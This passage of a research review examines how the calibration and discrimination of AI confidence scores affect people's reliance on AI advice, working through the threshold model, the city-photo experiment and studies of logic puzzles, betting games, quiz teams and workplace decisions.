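The ECE counts every gap between score and accuracy, but a gap changes a decision only when the user's threshold lies between the two. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) illustrates this with a rain forecast. On half the days it gives a 40% chance of rain when the true chance is 20%, and on the other half it gives 60% when the true chance is 80%. The ECE is 0.20, which is high, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% makes the same choice every day as they would if they knew the true chance.

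Errors spread over the whole scale also reduce the accuracy of decisions by much less than the ECE. Suppose an AI's scores run evenly from 50% to 99% and each is ten points too high, so the ECE is 0.10. A user who is right 70% of the time and follows the AI whenever its score is higher loses accuracy only on scores from 71% to 79%, by one to nine points. The average loss over all cases is 0.9 percentage points.

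Calibration still matters because a developer usually doesn't know who will read the scores. The 5-point shift that harmed none of the three users in the table would make a user at 62% or 82% lose one point. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates a theorem from the 1990s that scores are perfectly calibrated exactly when no user who takes them at face value could gain by reacting to them differently, whatever decision they face.

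Hu and Wu measure this with the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user could lose by trusting the scores in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.10, the maximum loss is between 0.01 and 0.20. Most users will lose less than this maximum, and many will lose nothing.

### When users misjudge themselves

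The threshold in the model is the user's real chance of being right, but people act on what they believe that chance to be. Suppose the 70% user thinks they are right 85% of the time. Calibrated scores of 80% and 60% are both below 85%, so this user ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time, just as if the AI had been underconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports this pattern in a study of 249 people, where those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. In the model, raising the AI's scores by 15 points would bring the 70% user back to 75%, because the AI's overconfidence would cancel out the user's.

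People seem to compare their own confidence with the AI's, at least roughly. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants calibrate their self-confidence, and those participants were more likely to go with the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's. This improved their reliance on the AI in some respects but not all.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how far people's use of advice falls short of the ideal. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and stated how likely they were to be right. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence before making a final decision. One of the seven advisers matched the participant in every respect. Four others differed from the participant in only one way, being 20 points more accurate, less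 accurate, more confident or less confident. The remaining two had the participant's average accuracy and confidence, but one's confidence tracked its accuracy closely and the other's did not track it at all.

The participants adjusted to the different advisers, and the advice usually helped. But they gave too much weight to their own judgment and fell well short of the accuracy a perfect user of the advice would have reached. The shortfall was especially large with the better advisers, and it persisted when Zonca and colleagues described each adviser's traits. In terms of the threshold model, people set the threshold for following the AI higher than their own accuracy justifies, so an underconfident AI does more harm and an overconfident one somewhat less.

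The bar may also move. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their final decision, made after seeing the AI's advice, was much closer to the AI's confidence than their initial self-confidence had been. Someone who works with an overconfident AI for a while might therefore become more confident in themselves too, an effect the model leaves out.

### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

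A calibrated score is right on average over all the cases that share it, but a user decides one case at a time and may have information that separates the cases where the AI is more likely to be right from those where it is less likely. Suppose an AI scores 50 answers at 80%. On 25 of them, the user is 70% likely to be right and the AI only 60%. On the other 25, the user is 50% likely to be right and the AI is always right. The AI gets 40 of the 50 right, so its scores are perfectly calibrated. But on the first 25, the user sees 80%, compares it with their own 70%, and switches to the AI's answer, which is less likely to be right.

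Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this problem using a card game with 703 participants. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black, and said how likely red was. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their guess. Three of the groups had a perfectly calibrated AI but differed in which cards participants saw. In one group, the researchers biased the sample so that the pile tended to be redder than the AI's score indicated when the participant saw fewer red cards. The cards participants saw therefore tended to mislead them about whether the AI's score was too high or too low.

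In this group, when participants started with the worse guess, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points less often than in the two groups where the cards and the AI's score fitted together better. So identical calibration gave different results depending on what the user knew. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then adjusted the AI's scores to account for participants' own confidence, which helped by only about two points.

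*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a more general result that, given only calibrated confidences from two predictors, no fixed rule for combining them, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee doing at least as well as the worse of the two. The threshold rule in the example avoids this limit because the example assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

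*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses a different mistake, in which people count the same evidence twice because their information overlaps with the AI's. For example, a doctor may treat an AI's recommendation as a second opinion when it rests partly on test results the doctor has already considered. Double-counting can make an informative signal harmful, which it never is to a user who combines it perfectly with what they know. When the overlap is small, a user who double-counts still gains from the AI. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes that user's decisions worse and a strong one makes them better. When it is high, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

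### Losses that a user can undo

The model's other assumption is that users take scores at face value. Dropping it shows that some of the damage is reversible. A user who knows that every score is 15 points too high can subtract 15, read 95% as 80% and 75% as 60%, and get back to 75% team accuracy. The user needn't even know the size of the shift, only that the higher of the two scores marks the cases where the AI beats them. (Whether people work this out from experience is a separate question, and the experiments on it give mixed answers.)

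If the AI instead shows 95% on every answer, a user who is right 70% of the time alone and takes the score at face value will follow every answer and get 70%. If they learn that the AI is also right 70% of the time, they have no reason to prefer either source and will still get 70% whichever they choose. They lose the five-point gain because the AI shows the same score on cases where it is right 80% of the time and cases where it is right 60% of the time.

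Only users whose own accuracy is in the middle lose those points permanently. A user who is right 50% of the time should follow the AI every time anyway. A user who is right 90% of the time and trusts the constant 95% confidence score drops to 70%, 20 points worse than working alone, but recovers completely after learning the AI's real accuracy.

A large enough plain shift can also destroy information, because scores stop at 100%. Adding 25 points to the scores in the example gives 100% and 85%, which a well-informed user can still tell apart, but adding 40 gives 100% for both. Something similar happens in real systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave most of its answers a score of 100 in Dai and Wang's tests. In *The Confidence Game*, most of the loss remained even for a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some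 of its datasets the AI's confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers.

Poor discrimination causes a permanent loss because recalibration can't make scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer choosing between two AIs may therefore do better with the less accurate one if its scores discriminate better.

### A less accurate AI that helps more

Li and Steyvers worked out when this happens. Their user follows the same threshold rule but knows what each score really means, so calibration drops out and only accuracy and discrimination are left. The user switches to the AI at the score where the AI's true accuracy equals their own. If the AI is right with probability θ and the user with probability h, team accuracy is

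$$h\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h) - \operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

Here d measures discrimination. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average confidence on right and on wrong answers, after converting each score p to its log-odds, or logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The part with h covers the cases where the user keeps their own answer, and the rest covers the correct answers they accept from the AI.

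The formula gives a rough estimate of how far better scores can make up for lower AI accuracy. For a user who is right 55% of the time, an AI with 66% accuracy and useless scores (an AUC of 0.50) gives a team accuracy of 66%. An AI with 55% accuracy and an AUC of 0.79 gives almost exactly the same team accuracy, so its better scores make up for eleven points of accuracy. But a user who is only guessing should always follow the AI, so for that user only the AI's accuracy matters.

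Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people recruited online. In each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours, with 150 dots in one colour and 100 in each of the others. They said which colour was most common and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then they saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer and rating, and finally saw the correct answer. Each participant worked with one of five assistants.

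The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a user whose chance of being right is always the group's unaided average.

| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

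With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people did better the more reliably its confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by AUC. People also did better with the 55% assistant, which was no more accurate than they were on their own, than with three of the four 66% assistants. Those three had AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89, and the odds of a correct final answer with them were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times the odds with the 55% assistant. People did about as well with the fourth, whose scores were just as good as the 55% assistant's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

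Participants in every group came within four points of the formula, which is closer than the results of Zonca and colleagues might suggest. But this comparison slightly overstates how well they did, because the formula ignores that people are surer on some trials than others, and a perfect user would use that information too. The groups were also small, with 21 to 23 people each. Participants saw the right answer after every trial, which gave them a good chance to learn what their assistant's scores meant, whereas many real users never find out whether the advice was right.

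An AUC of 0.99 is also far from typical. With scores that good, the AI's correct answers almost always get higher confidence than its mistakes, so the experiment shows that discrimination can outweigh accuracy, but not how often it does in real systems. The companion paper by Li and Steyvers is more informative about that. They paired 20 versions of real image classifiers with people's recorded answers to the same pictures, making about 4,000 pairs, and had software choose whichever answer was more likely to be right given its confidence. Their theory predicted the combined accuracy well (a correlation of 0.92). Better discrimination raised accuracy, but by about half as much as the theory predicted.

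## What happens when all the scores are too high or too low

The threshold model predicts that people will accept an AI's answers too often if its scores are all too high, and too rarely if they are all too low. Li and colleagues tested this in the first of two experiments by changing the scores while keeping the AI's accuracy the same.

The researchers recruited 126 people whose first language was English through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned 42 to each of three versions of the AI. Participants did the city-photo task described earlier, on which people working without help were right 65.1% of the time. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. An error of ten points is realistic, since Michael and colleagues found a gap of nine points across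 their 11 language models.

Participants practised on 10 photos, filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI, and then judged the 30 main photos, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice. They got no feedback at any stage on whether they or the AI had been right. For the main photos, the lack of feedback was meant to imitate real use, where the right answer often isn't available straight away.

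### What the rates count

The paper defines four measures for the main part of the experiment:

- The adoption rate is the percentage of tasks on which the participant switched to the AI's answer.
- The misuse rate is the percentage of tasks on which the participant switched to an incorrect AI answer.
- The disuse rate is the percentage of tasks on which the participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer.
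- The accuracy increase is the participant's final accuracy minus their accuracy before seeing the advice.

The first three figures can't all be percentages of the 30 photos. The AI was wrong on only 9 photos (30%), so the overconfident group's 41% misuse rate can't be the share of all photos on which people switched to a wrong AI answer. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues describe the adoption rate as the share of disagreements in which the participant took the AI's answer, which fits the numbers.

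As noted earlier, the disuse rate as worded includes photos that the participant had already got right, and the results support this reading. The AI was right on 21 photos, and at 65.1% accuracy a typical participant would get about 7 of those wrong. If the calibrated group's 73% disuse rate covered only those 7, each member would have taken the AI's correct answer about twice, which is too few to explain the 3.6-photo rise in their scores. So most of the 73% comes from photos that participants had already got right.

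### The results

| | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Adoption rate | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Misuse rate | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Disuse rate | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy increase (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Adoption rose by 29 points from the lowest scores to the highest, which were 20 points apart. Overconfidence increased misuse and underconfidence increased disuse, as the model predicts. Compared with the calibrated group, people gained 4.7 points less from the overconfident AI (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.9) and 5.4 points less from the underconfident one (2.1 to 8.7).

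These intervals are wide, and the experiment doesn't show whether overconfidence or underconfidence is worse. The two miscalibrated groups differed by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.91). For a user who is right 65% of the time and an AI that is right 70% of the time, the model predicts slightly more harm from underconfidence. The gap is in that direction but is far too small to support the prediction.

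Neither error seems to have had any upside, which is odd. People who follow an AI more often should adopt more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones, yet the overconfident group's disuse rate was the same as the calibrated group's. The overconfident group may have happened to start with more right answers, which would leave it fewer to gain from the AI. The disuse rate can't rule this out, because it rises when people start out better. A better start would also shrink the group's accuracy increase, so a little of the 4.7 points may not be due to the scores.

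The groups used the AI very differently but reported similar trust in it. On a seven-point scale, average trust in its predictions was 5.0 in the underconfident group and 5.2 in both the calibrated and overconfident groups. Trust in the confidence scores didn't differ significantly either. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised that it was miscalibrated.

This matters for the rest of the literature because most studies of trust measure it only by asking people. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, of which 24 measured trust only by self-report and two only by behaviour. If researchers had relied only on self-reports from these 126 people, they would have concluded that ten points of miscalibration make no difference.

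### The same results in photos

The rates are easier to interpret as photos per person. A participant's gain is the number of mistakes the AI's advice corrected minus the number of right answers the participant gave up. The disuse rate gives the number of corrected mistakes and the accuracy increase gives the gain, so subtracting the gain from the corrected mistakes gives the number of right answers given up.

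| Photos per person, out of 30 | Underconfident AI | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes corrected | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Right answers given up | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Gain | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

(The rows are rounded separately, so the last column is off by 0.1.)

If each participant had about 7 mistakes that the AI could correct, people with the calibrated or overconfident AI rejected its right answer on roughly a quarter of them, and people with the underconfident AI did so on about half. These under-reliance rates are the ones to compare with other studies. They are much lower than 73% and 83%, although the effect of underconfidence is larger.

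Underconfidence does have a small upside in these numbers, because people gave up 1.5 right answers each instead of 2.1. The misuse rate doesn't show this, perhaps because it also counts people who switched from one wrong city to another.

### The mediation analysis

Li and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the parts that pass through intermediate variables and the direct effect that remains. Here the treatment is the shift in scores, the outcome is the accuracy increase, and the intermediate variables are the adoption rate and either misuse (for the overconfident AI) or disuse (for the underconfident one).

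| Effect on accuracy increase, compared with the calibrated AI (points) | Overconfident AI | Underconfident AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through misuse or disuse | −6.2 | −9.1 |
| Through adoption | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Direct | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Total | −4.7 | −5.4 |

Neither direct effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, so Li and colleagues conclude that misuse and disuse fully mediate the harm.

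That result was almost certain before anyone took part, because the AI can change a participant's accuracy only if the participant changes an answer, and misuse and disuse are counts of changed and unchanged answers. Subtracting the photo counts splits up the same totals without a statistical model. Of the 4.7 points lost with the overconfident AI, 4.5 come from right answers that people gave up. With the underconfident AI, people lost 7.2 points by correcting fewer mistakes and regained 1.8 by giving up fewer right answers.

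The adoption path is positive in both columns, even though adoption rose with one AI and fell with the other. This is because of what the analysis holds constant. Among people with the same misuse rate, those who switch more are taking more of the AI's right answers, so switching looks helpful. When the disuse rate is held constant instead, people who switch more are taking more of the AI's wrong answers, so switching looks harmful.

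The analysis can't show why people switched. Li and colleagues randomised the scores but not the switching. Participants may have compared the score with their own certainty, as in the threshold model, or a high score may just have made the answer look more authoritative. Either explanation would produce the same table.

### Did the scores track the right answers?

Participants with the calibrated AI saw scores between 55% and 85%. The paper doesn't describe any link between a photo's score and whether the AI was right about it. If there was none, the scores could not distinguish the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

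In that case, if the scores were also spread evenly, even the calibrated AI would have an ECE of 0.075, not much lower than the 0.108 that the same calculation gives for the other two AIs. The experiment would then compare one AI whose errors cancel out on average with two whose errors don't.

A group that started at 65.1% accuracy and gained 11.9 points would finish at 77%, better than the 70% they would have reached by copying the AI every time. The scores gave no information about individual photos, so the extra accuracy has to come from the participants' own sense of which photos they were unsure about. A participant who recognises a bridge is nearly certain of the city, but may be guessing when shown an ordinary brick building. Since the AI is right about 70% of the time, the sensible policy is to keep the near-certain answers and use the AI's answers instead of guessing.

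Shifting the average score disrupts that policy. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. A participant who is rightly 75% sure of their answer will keep it if the AI's score is 70%, but a score of 80% will lead them to swap it for one that is less likely to be right. If they are rightly 65% sure, they will make a worthwhile swap at a score of 70% but not at 60%. So scores can do damage, or avoid it, even when they carry no information about the individual case.

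In a real system, scores usually have some discrimination, meaning they tend to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Users could lose or keep the benefit of this when all the scores shift. The experiment doesn't show how a ten-point shift would affect users of such a system. I would guess that it would do less harm to those who look at the order of the scores and about the same harm to those who look only at the level, but that is speculation.

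### Is a wrong score worse than no score?

Every group still gained from the AI. If each group started near 65%, the two that saw miscalibrated scores finished at about 72%, a little above the AI's 70%. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without scores, so it shows that a score ten points off is worse than one that is right on average, but not whether it is worse than no score.

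Li and colleagues consider hiding the scores but argue against it because users would lose the benefit of seeing the AI's uncertainty. That benefit depends on whether the scores contain some information about individual answers. If the scores in the photo task contained none, hiding them might have done participants very little harm.

It is hard to predict what people would have done without a score, because they got no feedback and could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them. Suppose a participant knows that they are right 65% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Agreement on 4 of the 10 practice photos would then imply that the AI is right 47% of the time, agreement on 5 would imply 68%, and agreement on 6 would imply 89%. Ten photos are too few to tell a poor assistant from an excellent one, which probably helps explain why the score had so much influence.

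### How much weight people give the number

Other experiments find that people respond to an AI's stated confidence. According to Li and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022) found that high scores can strengthen people's belief that an AI's suggestion is right, though people may not act on that belief. In the logic-puzzle study *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, the AI gave its confidence in words. Participants whose first answer was wrong rejected the AI's correct answer about 35% of the time when the AI expressed high confidence and about 86% when it expressed low confidence.

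A quiz tournament gave a very different result. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) followed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. The 16 AI systems came from an open competition and ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence score and short explanation, and then settled on a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions.

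One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer.

| Reason for the revision | Share of revisions | How often it led to the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AIs agreed with each other | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| Confidence scores | 2.2% | 52.3% |

Explanations accounted for another 4.4% of revisions and an AI's reputation for 2.0%. Confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched, either. Given how the scores performed, the players lost little by ignoring them. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence and the other gave a different answer at 80%. The team switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

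The 2.2% probably understates the influence of the scores, since scores can influence people who never mention them. Gor and colleagues also didn't vary the scores at random, so they can't separate the effect of a high score from the effect of an easier question or a better explanation. But the difference from the photo experiment is too large for these problems to fully explain.

The quiz players had more information than the photo participants for judging the AI's answers. The photo participants saw one AI's percentage and got no feedback. The quiz players could compare two AIs, read their explanations, argue with teammates, and learn over several rounds which systems were good. They also had reason to distrust the scores, because different people had built the 16 systems and a 93% from one did not necessarily mean more than an 87% from another. In about half of the cases, the players had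 no answer of their own or weren't confident in it. They adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of those cases, so a score could hardly have increased their reliance.

Scores that are all too high or too low are therefore likely to do the most harm when the score is the main thing users can see besides the answer. However, nobody seems to have repeated the photo experiment with explanations or a second AI added.

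### When the AI's confidence rubs off

*As Confidence Aligns*, a randomised experiment by some of the same researchers as the photo study, found that people's own confidence moves towards the AI's. The shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved, and it affected how well people's confidence matched their own accuracy. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct made the shift smaller.

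Someone who is right 65% of the time and knows it may feel 75% sure after working with an AI that reports 80% confidence, even though their answers are no better. While they are using the AI, this could partly offset its overconfidence, because people who are surer of their own answers are harder to persuade. Once the AI is gone, they are overconfident by ten percentage points. An underconfident AI would have the opposite effect, making people less confident in their own answers than they should be.

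The drift could also blur the difference between answers people are sure of and answers they are guessing at. That difference allowed participants in the photo task to do better than the AI alone. If someone's confidence on each photo moves towards a score unrelated to whether the answer is right, it becomes a worse guide to when they need help.

Two other studies suggest that this would matter. In *Are You Really Sure?*, improving the match between people's confidence and their accuracy made their reliance on the AI more rational in some respects, so worsening the match should make it less rational in those respects. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of AI help with memory and judgement, and leaving such work to the AI distorted the match between their confidence and their accuracy.

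We don't know whether any of this happened in the photo experiment, because Li and colleagues measured self-confidence only once, as a general trait, before participants saw any photos.

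## Confidently wrong and hesitantly right answers

In the city-photo experiment, the miscalibrated scores were ten points too high or too low on average. But an AI's average score can match its accuracy even when the scores for individual answers are misleading. Suppose an AI gets 70 questions out of 100 right. It gives a score of 90% to half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, and 50% to the rest. The average score is 70%, the same as the accuracy. But 15 wrong answers have a score of 90%, and 35 right answers have a score of 50%. A user who is right 65% of the time without the AI and relies on the scores will accept the 15 wrong answers and disregard the 35 right ones.

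The answers scored 90% and those scored 50% are right equally often, so the scores don't discriminate between right and wrong answers. Raising or lowering all the scores can't fix this.

### The logic-puzzle experiment

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer with a phrase expressing high, moderate or slight confidence, and then answered again. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right, so copying the AI every time would have nearly doubled that accuracy.

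On eight puzzles the AI's confidence matched its result, so it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven they were mismatched, so the AI was either confidently wrong or hesitantly right. The other five had medium confidence to make the AI more believable. Accuracy rose by 20 points on the matched puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

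The researchers also calculated an automation bias (AB), which covers people who started with the right answer and saw a wrong one from the AI, and a conservatism bias (CB), which covers people who started with a wrong answer and saw the right one:

$$\text{AB} = \frac{\text{Odds(first right, AI wrong, final wrong)}}{\text{Odds(first right, AI wrong, final right)}} \qquad \text{CB} = \frac{\text{Odds(first wrong, AI right, final wrong)}}{\text{Odds(first wrong, AI right, final right)}}$$

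| | Matched | Mismatched | High confidence | Medium | Low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

The numbers are easier to understand as ratios of counts, although the formulas give only approximately that. An automation bias of 0.46 means that about 46 people gave up a right answer for every 100 who kept it, so about 32% gave it up. With matched confidence, about 12% did. Converted the same way, the conservatism figures for high and low confidence give the rejection rates of about 35% and 86% mentioned earlier.

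### Is it the mismatch or the label?

Mismatched answers and high-confidence answers have the same automation bias, with the same confidence interval (0.34 to 0.62), because automation bias counts only the AI's wrong answers, and a wrong answer is mismatched exactly when its confidence is high. Matched wrong answers are likewise the low-confidence wrong answers, so matched and low-confidence answers both have an automation bias of 0.14. The conservatism figures should also agree in pairs, and they nearly do (6.29 and 5.96, 0.54 and 0.53), but the small differences are hard to explain.

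Participants didn't know which answers were right, and they accepted answers more often when the confidence label was high than when it was low. This is a sensible way to use a confidence score, but it hurt them when the researchers had made the label misleading. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a mismatch between confidence and correctness from the effect of the label itself.

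The gap between 20 points and 2 points is also weak evidence about calibration. Suppose an AI gives ten answers at 80% confidence, eight of them right, and ten at 20%, two of them right. A user who is right 26% of the time without help takes the 80% answers and otherwise keeps their own. The puzzle study's method would class 16 of the AI's answers as matched and four as mismatched. The user's accuracy rises by 37 points on the matched answers and falls by 13 points on the mismatched ones, even though the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated.

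All participants saw the same AI, so the experiment compares kinds of answers rather than better and worse confidence scores. The labels discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers. Of the 15 answers labelled high or low confidence, the label was correct on eight (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), barely better than chance.

All participants also got the puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so an apparent effect of the label could partly be an effect of the puzzle. The results for medium confidence give some reason to suspect this. If only the label mattered, people should follow wrong answers more often when they are labelled medium confidence than low, but the automation bias was 0.07 for medium and 0.14 for low. The intervals overlap slightly, so the difference may be chance, or the wrong medium-confidence answers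 may have happened to come with puzzles where participants were sure of their own solutions. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order and items may have distorted the results, and suggest randomising the order in future.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale, giving matched answers an average of 2.21 and mismatched answers 2.09 (p = 0.002). The researchers suggest that people sensed the mismatch but couldn't put it into words. A simpler explanation is that the matched puzzles may have had a slightly larger share of high-confidence labels, which would produce the same difference because high-confidence answers averaged 2.48 and low-confidence answers 1.87.

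### Which error costs more

The measured rates are still useful because they show how often people followed or rejected an answer given its confidence label, which lets us estimate the harm from each kind of error. High confidence on a wrong answer raised the share of people who gave up a right answer by about 20 percentage points, while low confidence on a right answer raised the share who rejected it by about 50 points.

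The harm then depends on how many users start out right. The table below keeps those rates the same and varies the users' own accuracy.

| Users' accuracy before advice | Right answers lost because a wrong answer had high confidence (per 100 wrong answers) | Corrections missed because a right answer had low confidence (per 100 right answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 5 | 38 |
| 50% | 10 | 26 |
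| 65% | 12 | 18 |
| 90% | 17 | 5 |

Hesitantly right answers did the puzzle solvers far more harm than confidently wrong ones. Most of them started with a wrong answer, so they had a lot to gain from the AI and little to lose. That also explains why accuracy still rose slightly on the mismatched puzzles. The two kinds of answer do equal harm to users who are right about 73% of the time. That threshold is higher when the AI is usually right, because it then has more right answers to be hesitant about than wrong answers to be confident about.

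This agrees with the threshold model, in which underconfidence hurts weak users and overconfidence hurts strong ones. However, the table assumes that people of different skill react to the labels in the same way, which is doubtful, especially at 90%.

### A betting game with planted errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, directly compared confidently wrong answers with hesitantly right ones. Participants saw 60 questions in a row, each with an AI's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then saw the result. The questions were about things that don't exist, such as a painting supposedly found in a hidden vault in 2020. Participants couldn't know the answers or look them up, so they had to rely on the score and their experience with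 the AI.

In the control group, the AI behaved the same way throughout. For the other groups, the researchers changed how it behaved on questions 11 to 15. One group saw five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, and another saw five right answers with scores between 10% and 40%. The other 45 questions followed the control group's pattern.

On those later questions, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, the group that had seen hesitantly right answers earned 4.2 cents, and the group that had seen confidently wrong ones earned 4.0 cents. Five misleading confidence scores reduced people's later earnings by roughly a fifth, in addition to the losses on the five planted questions.

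The gap of 0.2 cents between the two errors is too small to mean much. The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers, and people who saw one of them earned 4.8 cents per later question while people who saw three earned 5.0. Differences of this size evidently arise by chance in groups of 27 to 40 people. (Larger numbers of planted errors did lower earnings further, to 3.7 cents after seven and 2.9 after nine.)

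The bets differed more clearly, averaging about 5 cents after confidently wrong answers, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Hesitantly right answers also lowered bets, but much less. Dhuliawala and colleagues take this as evidence that confidently wrong answers damage trust more than hesitantly right ones.

Part of that difference probably comes from the AI's accuracy rather than its confidence. By question 15, the AI had been right on about 47% of its answers for the group with confidently wrong answers, 70% for the control group and 80% for the group with hesitantly right ones. People who have just watched an AI fail five times in a row have a good reason to bet less, whatever its scores were. No group saw five wrong answers with low scores, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence added. The result for hesitantly right answers is better evidence that confidence scores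 matter, because those people earned less than the control group even though they had seen a more accurate AI.

### Why the average didn't reveal the errors

The AI's normal behaviour in this game was to be right 70% of the time, with scores from 45% to 85% on right answers and from 20% to 55% on wrong ones. So every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these scores calibrated, but by the definition used here they aren't, since answers at 60% or 80% should sometimes be wrong. The scores did have excellent discrimination, with an AUC of about 0.96.

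A user who accepted every answer with a confidence score of 45% or more and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of the answers correctly. The control group judged 89% correctly, so those participants had more or less worked out the rule. The rule failed on the five planted errors and then worked exactly as before, but participants who had seen confidently wrong answers judged only 78% correctly. They lost money because they no longer fully trusted a signal that was still reliable. Late in the game, after question 40, their judgements were nearly as accurate as the control group's (90% against 92%), but their bets were still lower.

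In a real system this caution might help. Five confident errors in a row could mean that the AI has encountered a kind of case it handles badly, and then betting less is the right response. Caution was a disadvantage in the game because the researchers had decided in advance that the errors would stop.

The planted errors barely changed the ECE, which was 0.29 for the control group, 0.30 with hesitantly right answers and 0.28 with confidently wrong ones. (The paper prints these figures with a percent sign, but the way the scores were generated implies an ECE of about 0.27, or 27 percentage points, so the sign seems to be a mistake.) The ECE was slightly better with five confidently wrong answers than in the control because the AI's usual answers with scores between 70% and 85% were always right, which made those scores too low. A few wrong answers in that range bring the accuracy closer to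 the scores. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within the bin, so a developer who checked only the ECE would have seen no problem.

Confident errors on one type of question also lowered people's bets on another. In a further test with two groups of 31 people, the questions were a mixture of trivia and mathematics, and the planted confident errors were all of one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other.

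### Workplace decisions

Participants in the betting game could not form their own answers, because nobody could know anything about the questions. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) tested more ordinary decisions. In the study, 780 employees in Türkiye received 24 workplace scenarios, such as choosing a supplier or planning staff schedules, with the relevant evidence. They made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, decided again, and rated their own confidence. The AI was right in 12 scenarios and expressed high confidence in 12.

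| AI's advice | Correct final decisions | Participants' confidence in them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| Wrong, low confidence | 45.1% | 55.9% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 40.4% | 62.8% |

Accuracy was lowest when the AI was confidently wrong. Participants were 12 points less accurate after confidently wrong advice than after correct advice, but they were about as sure of their decisions.

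Mizrak and colleagues predicted that high AI confidence would lower accuracy when the advice was wrong. In their statistical model, the interaction between the correctness of the advice and the AI's confidence was not significant (p = 0.066), and they report the prediction as unsupported.

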